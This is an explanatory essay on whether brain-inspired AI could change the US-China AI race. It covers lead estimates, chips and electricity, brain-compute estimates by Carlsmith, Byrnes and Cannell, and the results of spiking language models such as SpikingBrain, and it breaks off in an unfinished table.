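# Would brain-inspired AI change the AI race?

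## The race today and what counts as brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI covers hardware, models and learning methods that copy some feature of the brain. It has a long history but, so far, a small place in the industry. The leading AI systems of 2026 owe most of their strength to scaling, improving deep learning by adding computing power, data and model size. Companies and countries racing to build more capable AI compete mainly by scaling faster than one another. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

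Some researchers expect a system closer to the brain to overtake scaled deep learning. If they are right, today's leading firms may own the wrong assets, or they may adopt the new method quickly and keep their lead. The outcome depends largely on which kind of brain-inspired system arrives, and the term covers several that have little in common.

### How scaling works

A deep learning system is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations. Each step uses adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins with random parameters. A training program gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the network can write, translate and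 program. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to successful answers.

Every nudge costs arithmetic. For language models a standard rule of thumb gives the total, the training compute, as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and C is a count of single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that now serves as the industry's unit of account, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would keep 2,000 of them busy for about three months. The largest runs today are far bigger.

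Developers pay for more compute because the return is fairly predictable. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation on AI policy, ranks the link between more compute and better performance among the best-supported findings in machine learning. But if a tenfold increase in compute produces one improvement, the next improvement of similar size takes roughly another tenfold increase. Kembery thought that a training run ten times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might cost billions of dollars. A firm that wants to stay in front therefore needs capital, chips and electricity, and a shortage of any one wastes the others.

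Kembery calls this arrangement a technological paradigm, a term borrowed from the economist Giovanni Dosi. It covers both a pattern for solving problems and the firms, laboratories and institutions that grow up around that pattern. On this view, an AI paradigm consists of a learning method, the hardware it runs on and the skills its builders need. Under scaling, the method is training very large networks through small adjustments, the hardware is clusters of graphics chips, and the skills are raising money and building data centres.

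Methods also improve constantly within the current paradigm. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 13 months. These gains let developers do more with the same assets, whereas a new paradigm would change which assets matter.

### Who leads, and by how much

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies behind them. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Many of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so anyone can download and run the models. The three American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights private.

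A lead in this race is best stated as the time since the front-runner reached a particular rival's current level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a public proprietary model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323.

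The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index. *How far behind are open models?* instead uses 17 separate benchmarks, including eight that are private so that developers cannot see their questions. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gives the general view among Western experts.

| Who trails | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
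| Best Chinese open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
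| China, by experts' estimate, September 2026 | about 6 months | Volz and Metz |

A fair estimate of the American lead over China is about six months, with three months as the low end. The private benchmarks give reason to suspect that three months understates the lead, since questions from public tests can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to them. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lead even longer.

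The race looks much closer when measured in benchmark points than in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points, beat Kimi's 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53. Because the whole gap is a few months, the choice of test matters a good deal.

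The US lead over China may be about to grow. In November the US government and American laboratories moved against three of the ways Chinese developers had kept up: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Parekh projects a lead of nine months, up from three to six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit. Both are commentators' projections, and the curbs are only weeks old.

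### Money, chips and power

The gap between the US and China is far wider in resources than in capability. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee. Chan said in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. By October, their plans came to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

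Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few of the same firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of global AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter of the global total, equivalent to about five million H100s. But owning chips and building the best models are partly separate businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, while Google rents out much of its own capacity or uses it outside its laboratory, Google DeepMind.

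Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) combine these two gaps and calculate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls are a large part of the reason Huawei is behind. Chan explains that Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they push older equipment beyond its normal limits, which makes each chip more expensive and more likely to be defective.

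Still, comparing Huawei with Nvidia overstates Chinese developers' handicap, because they don't depend on Chinese chips alone. Domestic chips made up only about 41% of China's market in 2025, according to Chan. Production is also rising. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to make 500,000 chips. Chan attributes China's closeness in the race partly to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation. A large chip deficit has therefore left Chinese developers only months behind, and any estimate of what a new paradigm would change should take into account that followers already manage with less computing power.

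China, however, has the advantage in electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. American developers warn that they cannot connect to the grid fast enough. Chan says that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and built the equivalent of the entire US power system in four years. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this buildout could help China narrow the gap.

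Chan also doubts that the United States and China are running the same race. American companies are spending to pursue AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI too, but Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories and robots.

### Four kinds of brain-inspired AI

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in hardware. An ordinary computer stores and processes data in separate places, and its processors spend most of their time and energy moving data between the two. Neurons and their connections store and process information at the same time. Intel's Loihi, a typical neuromorphic chip, keeps memory next to processing and computes only when a signal arrives. The brain's low power use motivates the field. According to *Brain-inspired computing* (Mehonic and Kenyon, 2021), a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a digital simulation of an artificial network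 of about the same size, though not necessarily the same ability, draws 7.9 megawatts, nearly 400,000 times as much.

Such chips could alter the race by making hardware cheaper to run. They would relieve the shortage of electricity and perhaps the dependence on the most advanced factories, but the learning method could stay the same. Mehonic and Kenyon, two engineers who want much more funding for the field, see neuromorphic chips working alongside conventional computers in sensors, robots and other uses that involve noisy data. They do not expect these chips to replace digital ones.

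Brain-styled models imitate the brain in software. The units of a spiking neural network send brief pulses and otherwise stay silent, while units in an ordinary network pass on a number at every step. SpikingBrain, a language model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses a scheme of this kind on conventional graphics chips. Silent units save energy only if the hardware can skip them, so spiking models are often paired with neuromorphic chips. The main expected benefit of spiking models, as with the chips, is lower energy costs. A spiking model can also use a different learning rule, but it does not have to.

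A brain-like learning algorithm is a more radical proposal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a general AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's, whatever chip it runs on. Nobody has built one, but researchers have tested some brain-like methods in small experiments. In one such method, predictive coding, each layer of a network learns from its own local prediction errors. The appeal is that a brain-like algorithm might learn from less data than an LLM needs and keep learning every day, as people do. A child is fluent after hearing some tens of millions of words, while an LLM trains on trillions. An LLM's parameters also mostly stay fixed after release.

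A method with those properties might do things that scaling cannot, or do the same things with far less data and compute. It might also run well on the graphics chips that American companies already own by the million. At least at first, knowledge of the method would be scarcer than the chips needed to run it.

Whole brain emulation avoids the search for that idea. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to map its neurons and connections, then simulate the map. A faithful copy would keep both what the original had learned and how it learns. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, is attempting this for a roundworm with 302 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Emulation would bring a different learning method into the race by copying the brain's, which nobody fully understands. Progress depends on microscopes and biology as well as computers, so the leaders in emulation may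 not be today's leaders in AI.

The difference between brain-inspired AI and ordinary deep learning is one of degree. The artificial neuron is itself a simplified biological one, and the networks that first made computers good at recognising images took their layout from the visual cortex. Mehonic and Kenyon trace many concepts in current AI to neuroscience communities of the 1970s and 1980s. Zhang Xu, president of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, traces the influence back to the 1950s and 1960s in an interview presented by 冀 (2026), *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户*. A sensible rule is to keep the label "brain-inspired" for systems that copy a feature of the brain that standard deep learning leaves out, such as pulses, memory inside the processor, or learning from local signals.

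Zhang argues that AI later drifted away from brain science and came to rely on huge quantities of graphics chips and data. In Zhang's view, this approach has now hit a bottleneck, which gives China a chance to overtake by switching to a different one. Zhang, who helps set up companies in the field, has a stake in this claim. AI does rely heavily on chips, data and power, but the frontier scores that Raschka tracks kept rising through 2026, so any bottleneck has shown up in costs and not yet in capability.

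### What a shift could change

A new paradigm could change when very capable AI arrives, or who leads and by how many months, and either can happen without the other. If Google found a brain-like learning method and ran it on the chips it already has, AGI might come years sooner with much the same companies in front. If a neuromorphic design let Chinese factories make chips that match Nvidia's using their older equipment, the order of the countries might change while the date hardly moved.

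The possibility of a paradigm shift affects forecasts even if no shift comes. Forecasts that extend today's trends in compute and capability depend on scaling remaining the dominant paradigm throughout the forecast period. A forecaster who gives a new paradigm even a one-in-ten chance has to allow for the possibility that timelines and leaders will differ from what those trends suggest.

Scaling also makes the race unusually easy to monitor. Frontier models need clusters so large and expensive that, as Kembery points out, they are difficult to hide, and analysts can count chips to work out who can build what. If a method needed far fewer chips, analysts could no longer do this, and a rival could catch up or pull ahead before anyone outside its laboratory knew.

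## How much computing power a brain-like system would need

The main evidence that AI could run on far fewer chips is the human brain. It does the full range of human cognitive work on about 20 watts (Mehonic and Kenyon's figure), and it learns to do so within a few decades from what one person sees, hears and tries. A general learner can therefore work without a data centre, but it is much less clear how much of the brain's efficiency a computer could match.

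Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the genetic instructions for building a brain are also short. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, so the genome is far too short to list the strength of each one. It can only hold general rules for growing a brain and for changing the synapses with experience. Byrnes infers that people could discover those rules and write them as a program.

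People use those rules for nearly everything they do. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats a similar small circuit about 100 million times, and people use it for sight, speech and planning alike. The same design let them invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with survival on the African savannah. Byrnes believes that all this depends on a fairly simple, general learning method that LLMs lack. Some neuroscientists would dispute that the cortex is so uniform, but the argument from the genome holds either way.

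### From brain activity to a training run

To compare a brain with a training run, someone has to express its activity in FLOP. The most thorough attempt is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith's preferred method counts the pulses, or spikes, that arrive at synapses, and multiplies by the arithmetic needed to imitate the effect of each one:

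10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith also checked this range by comparing the visual cortex with artificial networks that recognise images, which gave weak evidence that the range is not much too low. Another check used Landauer's principle to suggest an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so with its 20 watts the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is under a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

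A person reaches adulthood in roughly 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. The computation in a lifetime of learning is therefore about

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is small by industry standards. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in September 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 such lifetimes. Newer models have probably used more compute, since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November.

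The computing power a brain-like system would need depends heavily on the estimate of brain activity. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in a lifetime | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1/50,000 | 7 hours | 17 seconds |
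| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | 29 days | 28 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 8 years | 46 hours |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times | 79,000 years | 53 years |

Real training would take longer than the table shows, because its figures are based on dividing the work perfectly among the chips. A computer can read many books at once, but some lessons depend on earlier ones, just as a child learns to multiply before learning algebra. Nobody knows how much developers could shorten a brain-like system's training.

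Even so, the leading companies could afford a lifetime of computation at any rate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The uncertainty matters much more for everyone else. A university group could train a brain-like system overnight at the low end of the range, but at the high end it would need eight years or a far larger cluster.

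Neuroscience cannot yet narrow the range much. Carlsmith noticed that experts' answers depended heavily on their starting assumptions. Some begin with simple models of neurons and add detail only when evidence shows it is needed. Others begin with the full chemistry of the cell, including signals that bypass synapses, and want proof before they leave anything out.

The brain's advantage in energy use is easier to estimate. At 20 watts, 10⁹ seconds of brain activity use about 5.6 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $560 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. H100s would need about 690,000 chip-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, they would use 690 megawatt-hours, over 120 times as much as the brain. Some of the brain's efficiency comes from the neurons themselves, so a program on ordinary chips would not share it. But the extra energy use would hardly hinder a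 developer. Byrnes (2023) calculates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a computer drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would use about $2 of electricity an hour, less than a minimum wage.

### The case for a single graphics card

Byrnes goes much further than Carlsmith. The 2023 post gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for about $1,600, could run an AGI at human speed. Byrnes counts a system as AGI only if it can do science as well as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. The estimate assumes that developers have had three years to make the software efficient after the method becomes widely known.

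Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes per second at each synapse and the FLOP per spike. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are the better guesses, and counts one FLOP per spike. With some margin, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An RTX 4090 graphics card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is within that range.

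Byrnes argues that even this is too high, because imitating neurons is an inefficient way to run whatever method they carry out. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. The Super Nintendo console of 1990, for example, ran at about 3 megahertz, but copying its behaviour perfectly required a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Less exact copies had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that programming the brain's method directly would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but admits to having no justification for that number.

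By 2025 Byrnes had extended the claim to training, writing in *Foom & Doom 1* that a single gaming card might train an AGI from scratch with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 would take about a year to do a thousandth of that.

The claim that one card could train a brain-like system is much bolder than the claim that one could run it. A card that can only just run the system at human speed would take about 20 years to train it, if the system learned from as much experience as a person does. Finishing in a year would mean running at 20 times human speed, which leaves about 4 × 10¹² FLOP for each second of experience, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. One card could be enough to run the system without Byrnes's factor of 100, but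 training it on one card would require a good part of that factor, or a system that learns from much less experience than people do.

Byrnes has better support for his claim that training a brain-like system should take little computing power compared with running it. Raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI systems like today's, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that the ratio of training to a year of work is several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap, beyond the fact that the algorithms differ.

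Language allows a rough comparison between brains and AI models. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, estimated in the comments under Byrnes's post that the language areas of one person's cortex do 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP of learning. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 30 to 300 times as much, and used nearly 1,000 times as much text. The compute ratio is shaky because it depends on how synapses are translated into FLOP. The data ratio doesn't, so it is more reliable.

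### Memory, and chips built for something else

Carlsmith warns that memory is often a tighter limit on brain modelling than the number of operations. Storing the synapses in one simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the wiring at every step. Even at one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses fill 100 terabytes. Storage alone would require over 4,000 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,250 H100s.

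Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of information that LLMs also store, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Byrnes estimates that this tenth holds about a gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10 gigabytes, based on how far developers can compress LLMs and how much more of this information an LLM contains than any person knows. Each synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might have to be stored in 1,000 synapses.

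In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit from 10 gigabytes to 100, while keeping the 75%, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, an American who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. But 100 gigabytes does not fit on the card. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so going through everything the system knows would take a tenth of a second instead of a hundredth. Byrnes thinks this is tolerable because people draw on only a small part of their memory at any moment. That may well be right, but using a single card would then depend on a clever method of storage that nobody has designed.

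Cannell objects that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying large, full tables of numbers, fetching each number from memory once and using it many times. Brain circuits are sparse, with most possible connections missing, and each existing connection does a little work at a time. Cannell estimates that a chip using zeros for the missing connections would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to do the brain's 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A chip that skipped the zeros would have to fetch roughly one byte for every operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹². Cannell concludes that one brain would need about 100 of these cards.

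Byrnes again answers that knowledge can be compressed, and Cannell replies that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. Byrnes doubts that the brain uses bulky storage to save computation. If it did, it should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact model like GPT-3, but Byrnes's rough figures suggest it gets a tenth as much. The two also disagree about how much of human ability GPT-3 matched, so the comparison does little to resolve their dispute.

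The gap between one card and 100 matters less for the AI race than it might seem, because a small company can afford 100 cards, which cost about $160,000. Cannell has also argued that training would take around 1,000 graphics chips because of memory requirements, which is still far fewer than the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in Colossus 2. Memory is a strong objection to the claim that a brain-like system could run on a gaming PC, but a weak one to the broader claim that it would need much less hardware than frontier AI uses today.

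If developers could run a brain-like method only by processing all the zeros in its sparse circuits, a lifetime of learning would take 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²³, and much of the saving over today's methods would disappear. Neuromorphic chips would suit sparse circuits better, and Cannell expects computing to move in that direction anyway. But designing a new chip and manufacturing it in quantity takes years, and until then the owners of the largest stocks of graphics chips would be best able to run the method despite the wasted computation.

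### What evolution did first

The lifetime calculation begins at birth, so it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped the newborn brain. If AI developers had to repeat that selection, they would need an impractical amount of computation. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose "bio anchors" forecast of AI timelines used Carlsmith's numbers, estimated that all nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 200 trillion times the computation in the Grok 4 training run. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a tiny worm.

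The human genome holds only 750 megabytes, too little to encode most of what an adult knows, so people must learn most of it during their lives. The genome still has plenty of room for useful wiring, instincts and well-chosen settings for the learning process. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could work out the necessary parts of these by trial and error, but that is a guess about biology that no one has tested yet.

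Even a short set of instructions can take a lot of computing power to find. Guessing a 20-character password at random, for example, could take longer than the age of the universe. Evolution's contribution may therefore add little to the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, but a great deal to what is needed to discover how to build one. Developers have advantages that evolution lacked, however. They can examine working brains, reason about why a design fails, and aim directly at intelligence, whereas evolution selected for survival.

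### The first version that works

Carlsmith's numbers describe the brain itself, and the first artificial system to learn in the same way would probably be less efficient. Cotra gave only 5% weight to the hypothesis that the computation a brain does in a lifetime would be enough, and even under that hypothesis raised the central estimate to about 10²⁸ FLOP. One reason is that engineered systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones, but this may double-count the inefficiency, since Carlsmith's figure already includes the compute needed to imitate neurons on computer chips. The other is that if so little compute were enough, somebody should have stumbled on AGI already, though this carries less weight if nobody has tried the method.

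The history of deep learning supports expecting early versions of a brain-like system to need extra compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes an experiment comparing later networks with AlexNet, the program whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. Researchers retrained the later networks until each matched AlexNet's score. The best network of 2019 used 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

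With a similar penalty, the first brain-like system would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still less than a tenth of the computing used to train Grok 4. Cotra's figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is 20 times the Grok 4 run. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around 2027, but only a handful of companies could pay for a run that size.

Byrnes's three years of improvement might also fall short. If the efficiency of brain-like methods doubled every 8.4 months, the pace Kembery reports for language models, they would become about 20 times more efficient in three years. A first version that needed 1,000 times too much computing power would then still need 50 times too much. A young field might improve faster, but whether the system can run on a gaming PC then depends on how crude the first version is, as well as on how efficient the brain is.

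### Why cheap training does not mean a cheap search

The leading companies have had enough compute for a lifetime-sized run for years. Training PaLM in 2022 took more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody has used that much compute on a brain-like AGI because nobody knows what program to run. Carlsmith's estimates are of the hardware that would be enough with the right software, and he cautions that this software may be very hard to create.

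Studying the brain more closely has not yet produced the program. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm's nervous system since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation built from it behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of an old microprocessor, where they could observe and alter every part. The methods found patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information. Better recordings of the brain might not explain how it processes information either.

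Byrnes accepts that the search is hard, and notes that the dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes argues that a simple answer can still take decades to find. For example, researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Even a correct theory of the cortex would need proving, and the full test is to build and train a system based on it and see what it can do.

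Every test of a brain-like design would use compute, including the ones that fail. This is already true of scaling, where the final training run is only part of the compute used to develop a model. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that companies put a lot of their total compute into experiments to find the best training recipes.

The largest companies have enough computing power to test many designs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 such runs a month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the same site could try about 460 brain-like designs a month at 10²⁴ FLOP each. Researchers would reject most ideas in much smaller experiments, which a university can also run. Ten thousand full attempts would take the Atlanta site almost two years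 and use 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. All of them would fail if the researchers had not yet thought of the right design.

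## What brain-inspired chips and models have achieved

Nobody has yet found the brain's learning method, but engineers have copied simpler features of the brain, mainly using spikes and keeping memory beside processing. They designed most of these chips and models to save energy.

### How spikes save energy

A spiking unit keeps a running total of the signals it receives. In the usual version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a little of the total leaks away at each step. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and starts again from zero. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, used these settings for part of a small spiking language model:

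total = 0.95 × previous total + new input

spike = 1 if total ≥ 1, otherwise 0

With a steady input of 0.3, the total goes from 0.3 to 0.585 to 0.856, and the unit fires at the fourth step.

An ordinary unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. Spikes are all 0 or 1, so a unit that receives them doesn't need to multiply. It adds the weight when a spike arrives and otherwise does nothing.

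*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' language model, estimates how much energy the model saves by using spikes in place of multiplication. On the assumed chip technology, multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers takes 1.5 picojoules, while adding an 8-bit number takes about 0.03. The model sends an average of 1.13 spikes for each number an ordinary model would multiply, which takes about 0.034 picojoules, or 97.7% less energy. Ordinary models can also use 8-bit numbers, which reduces the saving to 85.2%.

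Both figures leave out the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory. A chip can skip a fetch only when an input sends no spikes at all, which is true of 18.4% of the inputs in SpikingBrain. Neuromorphic chips use less energy on the remaining fetches because they keep the weights next to the circuits that use them.

Graphics chips do not skip units that output zero. In Liu's model, about 90% of the signals sampled from the first spiking layer were zeros, but on an ordinary Nvidia card the model produced 22.8 tokens a second, compared with 91.5 for a conventional model of similar size. Liu's model also used roughly three times as much energy per token.

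### Why spikes are hard to train

An ordinary training program decides which way to adjust a parameter by calculating how much the output would change if the parameter changed slightly. For a spiking unit, that change is almost always zero. For example, a unit whose total rises from 0.50 to 0.51 stays silent because it is still below the threshold. At the threshold itself, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is undefined. The calculation therefore gives the program no useful information for adjusting the parameter.

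The standard remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network uses real spikes to produce its answer, but the training program calculates the adjustments as if each spike were a smooth curve. Liu's version sets the slope at 1 / (1 + 4a²), where a is the distance between the unit's total and its threshold. A unit exactly at the threshold gets a slope of 1, and a unit 1 away gets 0.2. This makes training possible, but the adjustments are approximate.

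A computer also has to work through a spiking network's time steps in order, because each unit's total depends on its previous total and on whether the unit has just fired. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, can process every word of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training.

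*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) compares a transformer with spiking and non-spiking versions of another design, RWKV, all trained on the same data. RWKV carries a running summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer compares each word with the earlier ones. The scores below are losses, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

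| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | RWKV without spikes | RWKV with spikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.20 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.01 | 3.18 | 3.48 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.67 | 2.84 | 3.06 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the spiking model was worse than a transformer trained with a tenth as much compute. A single larger run at 10²⁰ FLOP reached 2.76, which was also worse than the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The spiking model therefore needed more than ten times the training compute to match the transformer, although about two-fifths of the gap at 10¹⁹ FLOP comes from RWKV rather than from spiking.

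The part of the gap caused by spikes shrank from 0.34 to 0.23 as compute grew. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at around 10²² FLOP. That is a long extrapolation from small models, and 10²² FLOP is still only 1/50,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Liu's SymbolicLight model came much closer to the performance of a conventional model by using fewer spikes. Spikes feed some of its calculations, while ordinary numbers carry most of the information between layers. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 8.90, compared with 8.27 for a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on the same text (lower is better). The two models did about equally well on five standard tests. These results are encouraging for hybrid models, but Liu had not checked whether the training data included any of the text used to measure perplexity.

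### Spiking models made from ordinary ones

Developers can avoid most of these training problems by starting from a transformer that is already trained. Both of the original SpikingBrain models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, began as Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers swapped most of its attention, the part that compares words with one another, for versions that need less computation, then trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens.

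Pan and colleagues describe this as about 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. But SpikingBrain started from Qwen2.5, which had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. The method is a cheap way to convert a model that another developer has already trained.

SpikingBrain's units are also much simpler than biological neurons. They don't model the gradual leak of charge from a neuron, and during training each one calculates its number of spikes in a single step, by dividing its input by a threshold and rounding. Software can later convert that number into a series of spikes for a neuromorphic chip. In effect, SpikingBrain is a conventional network with rounded numbers, trained by conventional methods.

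SpikingBrain2.0, released in April 2026, was built from the smaller Qwen3-4B and trained on only 14 billion more tokens before its final training on instructions and reasoning. The table compares the converted models with Qwen models. MMLU tests general knowledge, MATH contains competition problems, and AIME is a difficult American mathematics exam.

| Converted model | Test | Its score | Qwen's score |
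| --- | --- | --- | --- |
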